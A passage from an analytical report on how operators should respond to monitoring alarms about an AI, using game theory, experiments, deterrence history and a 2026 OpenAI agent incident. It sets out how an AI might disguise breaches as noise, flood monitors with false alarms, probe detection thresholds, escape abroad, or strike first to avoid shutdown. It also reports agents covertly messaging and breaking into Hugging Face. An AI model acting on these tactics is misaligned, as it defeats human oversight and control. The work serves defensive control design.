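*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment on how people deal with such mistakes. In it, 384 people played a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a player could pay a cost to give the other a benefit 1.5 to 4 times as large. In the main sessions, a computer reversed one choice in eight. Players knew when their own choice had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they could not tell an accident from a betrayal.

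When the benefit of cooperating was at least twice the cost, players usually let a first defection pass. They cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds immediately after it, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. They tended to hold off until a second or third defection, much as a graduated response escalates only after further alarms. Most of this leniency was therefore not random, as it is in generous tit-for-tat.

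Fudenberg and colleagues then calculated how well each strategy would do on average against the mix of strategies people had used. The columns show the ratio of benefit to cost.

| Strategy | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
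| Grim trigger, but only after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |

When cooperation was most valuable, grim trigger earned about 19% less than the strategy that waited for two defections and then forgave. More surprisingly, the player in the last row, who never forgave but waited for three bad rounds in a row before giving up, did almost as well as the forgiving players. Holding back after the first bad round mattered more than forgiving afterwards. This somewhat supports a design that ends in total shutdown, as long as a single alarm can't trigger it. However, the games lasted only about eight rounds, so permanent punishment was much shorter than it would be for an AI.

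Leniency did badly when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, where always defecting was the best strategy. Operators who get little from an agreement have less reason to tolerate doubtful alarms. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

### Requiring agreement before punishing

If one observer may be mistaken, it seems sensible to punish only when several agree. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) tested this with 252 people in groups of six. Each player could keep 20 points or put them all into a common fund, which was multiplied by 2.4 and shared equally among the group. Players then saw the others' choices and could pay 2 points to take 6 from any other player. In some sessions, each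 player had a 20% chance of seeing any given choice wrongly.

Under one rule, a single player could punish alone. Under the others, a punishment took effect only if at least two or at least three players chose the same target. In theory, requiring agreement protects cooperators well from mistaken punishment. Suppose three players in the group are willing to punish anyone they see defecting. A cooperator has about a 49% chance of being punished if each can act alone, but only a 0.8% chance if all three must agree. However, a real defector escapes about half the time under the stricter rule, because all three players have to see the defection correctly.

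The rules that required agreement before punishment raised cooperation when players had accurate information, but had no significant effect when the information was unreliable. With unreliable information, individual punishment raised the predicted chance of cooperation by 30 percentage points compared with having no punishment, although the effect weakened over time. Players who needed agreement were much less willing to vote for punishment when they might be wrong, so too few defectors were punished. Under all three rules, players with unreliable information earned less than they did when nobody could punish.

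This is a warning for operators who plan to put each alarm to a committee, whose members may hesitate for the same reason. It applies less to combining two automatic checks, which can't hesitate. An earlier experiment by Ambrus and Greiner found the opposite, that requiring agreement helped even when information was unreliable. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest the results may differ because Ambrus and Greiner's groups were smaller and stayed together, errors were half as common, and defectors were never mistaken for cooperators. An AI and its operators also stay together, but whether a defecting AI can pass for a cooperating one depends largely on how well it can hide a breach.

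### Breaches that look like noise

The usual objection to tolerance is that a clever AI will exploit it. If the AI knows that the operators ignore a single alarm, it can make a breach look like a meter fault, perhaps by exceeding the cap during a storm that is already disrupting the meters. It might also cause false alarms on purpose. If it raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% of days to 1%, a single alarm would indicate a real breach less than 1% of the time, and the operators would learn to disregard it.

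Some players in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment had similar ideas. A few described cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the computer. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit anyone who waits for two defections in a row before retaliating. Hardly anyone used exploitative strategies, and the best one would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative strategy in common use when the benefit was 4 times the cost, and about 5% more when it was twice the cost. The students had only 90 minutes in the laboratory, so they may have missed an advantage that a capable AI would find.

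Operators can limit this by judging the whole record instead of each alarm alone. A compliant AI should set off a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, and has a 0.6% chance of setting off three or more in a year. An AI that exceeds its cap every month would set off about 11 a year. A rule that treats the third alarm in a year as a breach would catch that AI quickly and would rarely flag a compliant one. An AI might still commit one or two small breaches a year without triggering the rule, which is tolerable when the breach is 200 extra chips.

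An AI needs to copy itself abroad successfully only once, so the operators have no long record to average over and can't wait for a third alarm. They need to act on the first alarm of such a copy, even though it is probably false.

The operators can also refuse excuses for unreliable evidence, as Green and Porter's firms do. If every alarm brings the same short suspension whatever the explanation, the AI gains nothing by making a breach look like an accident. It also has a reason to help the operators keep the meters working, since false alarms suspend it too. The suspension must be mild enough for the operators to impose it on an AI they believe is innocent.

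### Measures that can be undone

Acting on a doubtful alarm is much easier to justify when the operators can reverse the action. American planners recognised this when missiles began to replace bombers. A study for the National Security Council around 1960, reproduced by the National Security Archive, noted that the government could recall bombers already on their way to their targets if the warning proved false, but could not recall missiles. According to the study, the United States was unlikely ever to allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the strength of a warning system alone.

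Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly said he would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. The equivalent for an AI agreement is to make sure the operators can still shut the AI down after a delay. They then lose little by first checking whether the alarm is real. If the AI might escape their control within a few hours, they have to take a reversible measure before checking.

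Lowering the cap and cutting network connections are easy to reverse, but deleting every copy of the AI's trained parameters is not. Total shutdown lies in between, because the operators may keep the AI in storage and could restart it, but they haven't promised to do either. Whether they would restart it after a false alarm depends on who has to decide. Someone who restarts an AI that turns out to have broken the agreement will get the blame, while nobody may notice what is lost by leaving a compliant AI switched off. A mistaken shutdown may therefore be permanent even if the operators could reverse it.

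A more dependable design would stop every copy at any alarm, save its working memory as well as its trained parameters, and restart it automatically after three days unless a separate check confirms the breach. With a false alarm on one day in 1,000, a compliant AI would lose about one day a year, and the people who rely on it would lose its work for that day. Saving its memory can't undo a missed deadline or an interrupted medical service, but the loss is still very small compared with a 31% chance of losing the AI for good.

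The stop is still all-or-nothing as a deterrent. The AI gets the same three days for 200 extra chips as for 40,000, so the stop gives it no reason to prefer a small breach to a large one. The stop also deters very little by itself, because an AI that expects to run for years will hardly care about three days. It is meant to incapacitate the AI while the operators find out what happened. Deterrence has to come from what follows a confirmed breach. The operators still have to choose between one drastic penalty and several graduated ones at that point, but with much better evidence than they had when the alarm went off.

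## Does the risk of total shutdown give a compliant AI a reason to strike first?

Suppose an AI keeps to its agreement but expects to be shut down by mistake sooner or later. It might pre-empt this by disabling the shutdown system, or by moving copies of itself out of reach, while it still can. The threat of shutdown would then cause the kind of breach it was meant to prevent.

### The burglar downstairs

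Schelling described the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

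Schelling asked whether such fears could drive two rational players to attack. In his game, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. If h is 0.5, neither side wants a war. He then added a probability P that the other side attacks when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. Waiting is still better than attacking if

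P < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, peace holds as long as the chance of a mistaken attack is below 50% for both sides. One side's fear then doesn't increase the other's, because each can see that the other has no good reason to attack. If the chance exceeds 50% for even one side, both attack.

For an AI, a mistaken total shutdown corresponds to the mistaken attack in Schelling's game. In the earlier example, a compliant AI had about an 84% chance of a mistaken shutdown within five years under the all-or-nothing response, and about 11% under the ladder. If Schelling's game described a five-year agreement, and a successful first strike were worth 0.5 to the AI (h = 0.5), the AI would strike first when the chance of a mistaken shutdown was above 50%. It would therefore strike first under the all-or-nothing response and comply under the ladder. If h were 0.9, the limit would be 10%, and the AI would strike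 first under both.

In Schelling's analysis, fears build on each other when each side responds by adjusting its warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. Operators who become more afraid of an AI may make their monitor more sensitive. The AI then faces more false alarms and has more reason to strike first, which gives the operators more to fear. Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check how much evidence the other will require in an emergency. An automatic response helps a little because the operators can publish its threshold.

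### When both sides do best by attacking

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start by modeling a worse situation, in which humans and a capable AI have conflicting goals and the law treats the AI as its developer's property. A human attack could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means anything that could stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first.

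| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. The AI in this game expects its owners to shut it down deliberately, rather than because of a faulty meter, since an AI with more suitable goals would be worth more to them.

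Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening an AI with further penalties is useless if it already expects the worst. This applies to graduated penalties as much as to total shutdown. Either can deter the AI only if it expects to do reasonably well by complying.

On its own, a right not to be shut down keeps the AI from attacking only for some payoffs. To make the AI obey, humans have to leave it with more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. They also have to keep more than 3,000 for themselves. Otherwise they would rather leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. Humans can meet both conditions if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right for long.

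Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court would compensate either side if the other broke the deal. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it would get by launching a one-sided attack.

Mistaken shutdowns can undo this result. If there is a 0.1% chance of permanent shutdown between one exchange and the next, the AI can expect to earn only about 3,000 from trade (3 / 0.001), however patient it is, so it would do better by attacking. Discounting also lowers the value of trade. An endless series of exchanges would be worth only 300 to an AI with a discount factor of 0.99. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and they are wrong about such an AI when they suggest that including it would generally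 just mean more exchanges. The payoffs are only illustrative, and bigger exchanges would make trade worth more, but any risk of shutdown limits the value of future trade.

Even when trade is worth enough to make cooperation better than fighting, the two sides may still fight. Each wants to cooperate if the other does, and to attack if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With the payoffs above and trade worth 6,000, the AI prefers to cooperate as long as it thinks an attack by humans is less than 50% likely. If trade is worth 5,100, the limit is about 9%. An agreement that is only slightly better than fighting can therefore collapse over a fairly small suspicion that the other side will attack.

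Once an AI has property and contracts, humans can take them away in small or large amounts, so Salib and Goldstein favour penalties that vary with the violation. They would base each penalty on how much the breach helps the AI become ungovernable, even if it has done no harm yet. Some penalties would look severe by human standards.

### What the risk of shutdown costs a compliant AI

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by seizing control. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The AI earns r in each period that it runs. While it complies, humans permanently shut it down with probability p per period. It can instead take over, which costs C once and removes the risk of shutdown for good. With γ as the discount factor, the two choices are worth

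compliance: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

takeover: −C + γr / (1 − γ)

Suppose r is 1 and γ is 0.99. Takeover is then worth 99 − C. If p is 1%, compliance is worth about 50.3, so takeover is better if C is less than about 48.7, the value of nearly 49 periods of normal operation. If p is 0.1%, compliance is worth 91.0, and takeover is better only if C is less than about 8. If p is 0.01%, compliance is better even if C is zero, because the AI gets nothing in the period when it attacks.

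A response that often shuts down compliant AIs by mistake gives them a stronger reason to rebel, but only if they have no objection of their own to seizing power. To represent an AI that does object, Saklakov makes C so large that takeover is never worthwhile, whatever the risk of shutdown.

The probability p covers the shutdown of a compliant AI for any reason. If its developer is likely to replace it with a newer model next year, reducing false alarms will barely lower p. The operators would also have to promise something about replacement, such as keeping the old model in storage or letting it finish its own projects.

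Saklakov's model keeps p constant, but under a ladder the risk of shutdown rises with each alarm. The table extends the model to a ladder that shuts the AI down completely at the fourth alarm and never clears earlier alarms from the record. This calculation is not in Saklakov's paper. It assumes a 1% chance of a false alarm in each period and ignores what the AI loses at the lower rungs.

| False alarms so far | Value of compliance | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
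|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 87.7 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 48.7 |

The ladder gives the AI much less reason to rebel at the start than the all-or-nothing response does, but after three false alarms (the last row) the AI has just as much reason. If a takeover costs 20, the AI could comply at first and attack after the second false alarm. Clearing old alarms from the record would prevent this, but it would also encourage the AI to commit a series of small breaches (salami tactics). The lower rungs also make rebellion more tempting, because an AI that has already lost most of its chips has less to lose.

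Operators can make the same calculation. According to Saklakov, if the AI would lose nothing by attacking and both sides know it, the operators will try to shut it down first. The AI then has even more reason to attack, because an expected human attack in effect raises p. Peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off after a takeover and the operators know that.

### If the takeover might fail

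Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, which may make rebellion look far more attractive than it is. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with probability s, and that an AI that fails is shut down and gets nothing. Takeover is then worth 99s − C. Even if C is zero, a takeover with a 50% chance of success is worth 49.5, which is less than the 50.3 from compliance when p is 1%. This extension and the table below are not in Saklakov's paper either.

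| Chance of mistaken shutdown per period | Value of compliance | Chance of success needed for a free takeover to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |

An AI that is likely to be shut down even if it complies will attack even with a poor chance of winning. If its future is secure, it will attack only if it is almost sure to win. So when a takeover can fail, reducing mistaken shutdowns still gives a compliant AI less reason to attack.

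The result for a 50% chance also depends on the AI losing everything if it fails. If the AI could keep running on a tenth of its chips after a failed attempt, the attempt would be worth about 52, slightly more than compliance. A ladder should therefore respond to a confirmed takeover attempt with total shutdown, as the all-or-nothing response does.

A more patient AI is harder to reassure. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and a 1% chance of mistaken shutdown per period, compliance is worth about 99 and a successful takeover about 9,999, so a free attempt is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of success. To raise the required chance to 50%, the operators would have to reduce mistaken shutdowns to 0.01% per period. Patience made the AI easier to deter when the monitor never raised a false alarm. Here it makes the AI harder to deter, because an AI that cares about the distant future also cares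 about every mistaken shutdown that could happen before then.

### The case for a swift, certain shutdown

The opposite view is that a hair-trigger shutdown makes a first strike less tempting because it makes success less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this, in a comparison between nuclear deterrence and the race to build AGI. If a first strike succeeds with probability π, costs I to attempt and leads to a loss of D when it fails, it pays only if the prize is greater than

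(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With I at 1 and D at 50, the prize has to exceed about 7 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, 52 if the chance is 50%, and 460 if it is 10%. A shutdown system that is hard to disable can therefore deter even an AI with a lot to gain. Salib and Goldstein think an off switch that works only some of the time could be enough. They also suggest an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

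However, the formula assumes that waiting is safe, and it is less safe if unchecked alarms can cause a shutdown. Suppose the operators stop checking alarms before they act, and the chance of a mistaken shutdown rises from 0.1% to 1% per period. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of compliance falls by about 45%. If an attempt has no downside except the risk of shutdown, the faster response deters better only if it cuts the AI's chance of success by more than 45%, for example from 80% to below 44%. It might do that if the AI needs several hours to copy itself abroad. It would do much less against an AI that has prepared for months and can disable the shutdown system before an alarm sounds.

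Economists have found a similar tension in models of war. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) separates the temptation to attack a peaceful rival from the temptation to attack out of fear. More weapons always help to keep the peace when both sides have complete information, but they can make peace harder to sustain when the two sides have different information about their situation. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when conflict causes few losses and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, it encourages the other side to back down. A more threatening shutdown system is therefore most likely to provoke an attack from an AI that could win with few losses by acting first.

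Operators can make a takeover less likely to succeed without shutting down compliant AIs more often. In his December 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that a force able to survive an attack and respond with care and control protects against both false alarms and pre-emptive attacks. The equivalent for an AI would be several separate shutdown controls that it cannot disable all at once. The AI would then gain less by striking first.

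A temporary stop with an automatic restart also gives a compliant AI much less to lose from a false alarm. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each period and a discount factor of 0.99, compliance is worth about 97 if each alarm leads to a three-period stop, compared with 50.3 if it leads to permanent shutdown. This is nearly as good as having no false alarms, but only if the AI believes that the operators will restart it, since otherwise it will treat every stop as a possible permanent shutdown.

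Schelling thought a country might gain by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* reproduces a passage in which he mentions a paradox noted by the physicist Leo Szilard. A government might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution, because they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that no attack is coming. Operators could similarly let an AI see the records of its shutdown system, so that it can check that nobody is about to shut it down without cause. An AI that was planning a takeover would also learn from these records how much time it had left.

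## Do intermediate steps merely give the AI warning and time?

An AI already planning a takeover benefits from knowing how much time it has left, and it can learn this from the early steps of a graduated response. Suppose the AI under the computing cap has begun copying itself onto rented chips abroad. The monitor has detected only a small overrun at home, so the operators send a notice and ask for an explanation within a day.

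The notice helps a hostile AI in three ways. The AI learns that its operators have noticed something. It also learns a little about what the monitor can detect, because an overrun of 200 chips set off an alarm and last week's overrun of 100 did not. And it has a day to move its copies or hide evidence before the operators take away any chips. Under the all-or-nothing response, it would not learn that it had been caught until it was being shut down.

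### What three days of warnings cost

Suppose a hostile AI has a 1% chance each hour of getting to a point where shutdown no longer works, perhaps because enough copies are running outside the operators' control. Its chance of getting there within n hours is 1 − 0.99^n. An intermediate step that contains the AI, such as cutting off outside networks, might lower the hourly chance to 0.1%.

| What happens before shutdown | Hours | Hourly chance | Chance that shutdown comes too late |
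|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| One warning rung | 24 | 1% | 21% |
| Three warning rungs | 72 | 1% | 51% |
| Three rungs, the first of which contains the AI | 72 | 0.1% | 7% |

Intermediate steps do damage when they warn the AI without containing it. To keep the risk below 5%, the operators have about five hours if they only send notices and about 51 hours if they contain the AI first. The benefit depends on how well the containment works. If it only halves the hourly risk, the total risk reaches 30% after 72 hours.

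The table leaves out the effect of the warning. An AI that thinks it is undetected may work slowly to stay hidden, with an hourly chance of 0.1%. If a notice makes it hurry and the chance rises to 3%, the risk over a day is about 52%, compared with about 2% for a day of silent investigation.

These figures assume that the AI is hostile, but the alarm may be false. In the earlier example, shutdown did 100 units of harm and a copy abroad did 500. Suppose that notices do no harm and three days of containment does 15 units. Suppose also that after three days the operators know for certain whether the AI is hostile, and shut it down only if it is. Let q be the chance that it is hostile.

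| Response to the alarm | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Shutdown within an hour | 100 + 4q |
| Three days of containment | 15 + 128q |
| Three days of notices | 306q |

With notices, for example, the harm from a hostile AI is 500 units if it gets away and 100 if the operators stop it in time, which averages 306. Notices do the least harm if q is below about 8%, containment if q is between 8% and 69%, and immediate shutdown if q is above that. A single alarm in the earlier example was right about 8% of the time, which is very close to the threshold between notices and containment. Two independent alarms together were right about 99% of the time, which justifies immediate shutdown.

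Notices also let an AI test the monitor. If the monitor detects only overruns above 300 chips, an AI that adds 100 chips each week will get its first notice at 400 and can then run 300 extra chips indefinitely. Total shutdown would end the test at the first alarm. A ladder can vary the threshold so that the AI has no safe level to find. If the monitor picks a new threshold between 0 and 600 chips at random every day, it catches a steady overrun of 300 on about half of all days, and at least once in about 99% of weeks.

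### Rolling Thunder

Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, is the standard historical warning about gradual pressure. It began on 2 March 1965 and lasted three years and eight months, during which American aircraft flew more than 350,000 combat sorties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It neither persuaded North Vietnam to give up the war nor stopped it from sending troops and equipment into the South.

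Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* blames gradual escalation for weakening the effect of the US strikes on North Vietnam and giving it time to recover and adjust. Washington feared a confrontation with the Soviet Union and China, so it restricted what airmen could attack. They could not bomb an anti-aircraft missile site unless it had fired at them, and for the first two years they could not bomb the bases of the fighters that were attacking them. Washington also paused the bombing from time to time to see whether Hanoi was ready to make peace. The article reports that many of the airmen who took part still believe a less restrained campaign would have changed the outcome of the war.

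In the model's terms, most of these steps warned North Vietnam without containing it. Early attacks on the missile sites and fighter bases would have reduced its ability to resist later attacks. The restrictions let it keep those defences while it learned from the bombing what to prepare for.

Historians disagree about whether a sudden campaign would have worked. In *Air Power and Limited War*, Clodfelter compared Rolling Thunder with two American campaigns in 1972, Linebacker I and II, and found that they differed greatly in how well they served American policy. He agreed that President Johnson's political controls limited Rolling Thunder, but he also blamed civilian leaders, who could not agree on the bombing's purpose, and air force chiefs, who kept believing in the value of destroying vital industries. North Vietnam had little industry to destroy, so heavier bombing at the start would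 also have had few industrial targets.

The Linebacker campaigns are not a clean test of sudden force either. By 1972 North Vietnam was fighting a conventional offensive with tanks and artillery, which needed far more fuel and ammunition than a guerrilla war, so bombing could do more damage. American aims had also become more modest. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that Rolling Thunder failed, but that its planners had not intended it to win the war. Gradual bombing does not always fail. In 1999 NATO escalated its air campaign against Yugoslavia in stages, and Yugoslav forces left Kosovo at the end of it.

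Rolling Thunder is therefore good evidence that an opponent can use the time between steps to adapt. It is much weaker evidence that a single heavy blow would have succeeded, because bombing may have been unable to take away what North Vietnam needed. Even a sudden shutdown would have the same problem if it missed the AI's copies abroad.

### Gradual and sudden sanctions

Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, argues that escalating sanctions gradually can fail because it both suggests weak commitment and gives the target time to find substitutes. Western countries added sanctions on Russia bit by bit from 2014 to 2022, and Russia used those years to build up its defences and rearrange its supply chains. Itskhoki and Ribakova, whose work Iacoviello draws on, compare this to vaccinating the target against later measures.

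His older example is Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935. The League of Nations restricted Italy's access to credit and military goods but not to oil, partly because its members feared a wider war. Italy stockpiled, redirected its exports and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings to the state. Italy then completed the conquest, and the League's members gave up the sanctions.

In both cases the early measures were weak as well as gradual. The League's sanctions might have failed even if it had imposed all of them on the first day, since Italy could still buy oil. Russia could get around sanctions through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Its experience after the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also shows the limits of a sudden blow. Of the import restrictions that the main sanctioning countries introduced in 2022 and 2023, about 87% took effect in the first two months,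 according to Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*. Russia continued the war. (It had already had eight years to prepare, so this is not a fair test of suddenness either.)

Both graduated and all-or-nothing responses give an AI time to prepare, because a target can start as soon as it learns of a threat, before anyone has imposed even the mildest measure. Iacoviello notes that the mere possibility of League sanctions encouraged Germany to become more self-sufficient in the 1930s. Similarly, an AI that knows about total shutdown can start preparing on the day the agreement begins. The all-or-nothing response therefore also gives it plenty of time, but no sign that the time is running out.

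Warnings can also work. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions achieved their political aims in about a third of cases between 1914 and 2006. Iacoviello reports that the success rate rises above 50% when researchers also count explicit threats, because some targets give way before sanctions are imposed. A list of imposed sanctions leaves those targets out, so it understates how useful warnings are. Other researchers think even the one-third figure is too high, since military pressure or unrelated decisions explain some of the apparent successes.

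The order of the measures also seems to matter. Bayer and colleagues, also cited by Iacoviello, found that trade sanctions work better when financial sanctions come first. Financial sanctions quickly cut off credit and freeze assets, so the target has fewer resources for adapting to the trade sanctions. For the computing cap, this would mean restricting the AI's outside accounts and connections before cutting its chips.

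### OpenAI's partial fix

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards because the tests measured the agents' hacking skills. It had not intended the agents to reach the internet or communicate with one another. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

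| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find signs of tampering, close a known weakness and rebuild the service |
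| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A security alert goes off at 12:03 UTC, and responders start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

This case at first seems to support the objection. The operators took a partial measure, the agents got around it within days, and the breach that followed was much worse. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June until it understood what was happening, it would probably have prevented the break-in.

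The partial fix failed for a different reason, however. It dealt with the weakness that responders had found, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. But the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered, and OpenAI says the wider implications were not yet understood when it restarted the tests. The agents were therefore able to find another way to communicate the day after the restart.

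There is little sign that the fix warned any agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI launched nearly all of these agents after the rebuild, so they weren't running when the fix took place. The agent that started the main new message board worked out for itself that it could leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, so it is unclear how the earlier agents reacted.

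The new agents may still have benefited from the old ones' experience. OpenAI notes that it trained the main model involved while the first message board and internet access were available. Later reviews found that unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems increased during training, and that training sometimes rewarded it. Stopping the agents that were running on 5 July would not have removed those habits from the model. Operators who had an agreement with an AI would have the same problem if they stopped every copy and later restarted the same model.

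The incident also shows how much time an AI can gain from slow detection. More than 11 days passed between the agents' first internet access after the rebuild and the alert of 19 July. At the model's hourly chance of 1%, a hostile AI would have had about a 94% chance of getting beyond control in that time. If it had not escaped by then, it would have had about a 5% chance of doing so in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops. Those hours still mattered, because agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters during that time. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

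This complicates the temporary stop with an automatic restart, which otherwise looked like a good way to handle false alarms. OpenAI restarted its tests about two days after confirming tampering and closing the weakness it knew about. After a confirmed breach, a restart should therefore require that the operators can explain how the breach happened as well as that they have made a repair. A compliant AI would find such a restart harder to predict, so the promise of an automatic restart fits best where a separate check finds no breach.

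### Containing before accusing

The simplest way to avoid giving an AI useful warning is to skip the rungs that only warn. In the ladder for the computing cap, renting 40,000 chips already leads straight to the third rung. The response to preparations for that breach, such as opening an account with a foreign chip-rental firm, could also skip the notice under Salib and Goldstein's principle.

When an alarm is doubtful, the operators can contain the AI before they send the notice, by cutting its outside connections and freezing its cap. When the AI then learns what they suspect, it has fewer ways to use that knowledge. It can still explain itself, so the notice can still help correct honest mistakes.

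An AI may also misread a containment measure that comes without an explanation. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, METR found that they reacted in several different ways. One agent thought the error message meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another realised that it had lost access permanently and told the others on the message board. This is weak evidence, because most of the agents had already stopped running by then. But it suggests that withholding an explanation does little for the operators beyond causing some confusion, since when many copies are in contact, one that understands can inform the rest.

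Operators could try to hide a real containment measure among routine ones, for example by briefly cutting the AI's connections on one day in ten whether or not there is an alarm. For a compliant AI with one false alarm in 1,000 days, only about 1% of the cuts would follow an alarm, so a cut would give it little reason for concern. But if an AI has just committed a breach and believes the monitor catches half of all breaches, it can infer from a cut on the same day that there is a 91% chance it has been caught.

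To hide the alarm completely, the operators would have to wait for a routine cut. They could cut the connections for ten minutes every six hours, and not restore them if an alarm had gone off since the last cut. The AI would lose about 3% of its connected time. If it is hostile and has a 1% hourly chance of escape, waiting for the next cut adds an escape risk of about 3% on average and 6% at most. Waiting is worthwhile only if an immediate cut would probably fail, for example because the AI could react within seconds.

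Total shutdown can fail too, which warns the AI more clearly than any notice and shows it that the operators have already used their most severe measure. OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible for the July incident. Six days later, according to OpenAI, they found another version of the model still in use and shut it down too. This happened inside one company, with no sign that the version was hiding.

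Suppose an immediate shutdown has a 10% chance of missing a copy of the AI, and a day of investigation under containment would reduce that to 2%. If the immediate shutdown takes an hour, during which the AI has a 1% chance of escaping, the total risk is about 11%. If the operators instead contain the AI for a day, with a 0.1% chance of escape each hour, and then shut it down, the total risk is about 4%. The immediate shutdown is better only if the operators already know where nearly all the copies are, or if containment works badly.

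### What to announce and what to keep quiet

Keeping intermediate steps unannounced seems to solve the problem of warning, since an AI cannot prepare for a measure it does not expect, but it also prevents those steps from deterring the AI, as with the secret Doomsday Machine in the film. Before the breach, an unannounced network cut can only contain the AI.

Operators can announce that further measures exist without giving the details. Western governments did something similar in February 2022, when they promised to escalate sanctions if Russia continued the war but did not say exactly how. To see how this affected Russian imports, Egorov and colleagues compared goods that were about to come under sanctions with other goods, by product and country of origin. Imports of the goods about to be sanctioned fell many months before the sanctions took effect. Imports from a particular country also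 fell for goods that country never sanctioned but seemed likely to, because another country had already restricted the same product.

The escalation after April 2022 cost Russia almost $36 billion in imports by the end of 2023, about a month and a half of its normal imports. Two thirds of the loss came from goods that were only under threat of sanctions. A vague threat can therefore do real damage before anyone carries it out. But the same threat also gave Russia time to start rerouting goods through friendly countries, many months before those goods were sanctioned.

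The comparison with an AI has limits. Much of the damage presumably came from outside suppliers who stopped selling to Russia to avoid trouble. Vague rungs could work that way on chip-rental firms, which might refuse an AI's business if they thought regulators would soon forbid it, but such rungs would have less effect on an AI that needs no suppliers. Uncertainty also had less effect in later waves of sanctions, probably because it got easier to predict which goods would be next. An AI that sees several unannounced rungs in use will likewise learn the pattern.

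Vagueness about the penalty also makes the threat harder to believe, as Schwartz and Horowitz's first experiment suggested. An AI that does not know what will follow a breach may assume that nothing much will.

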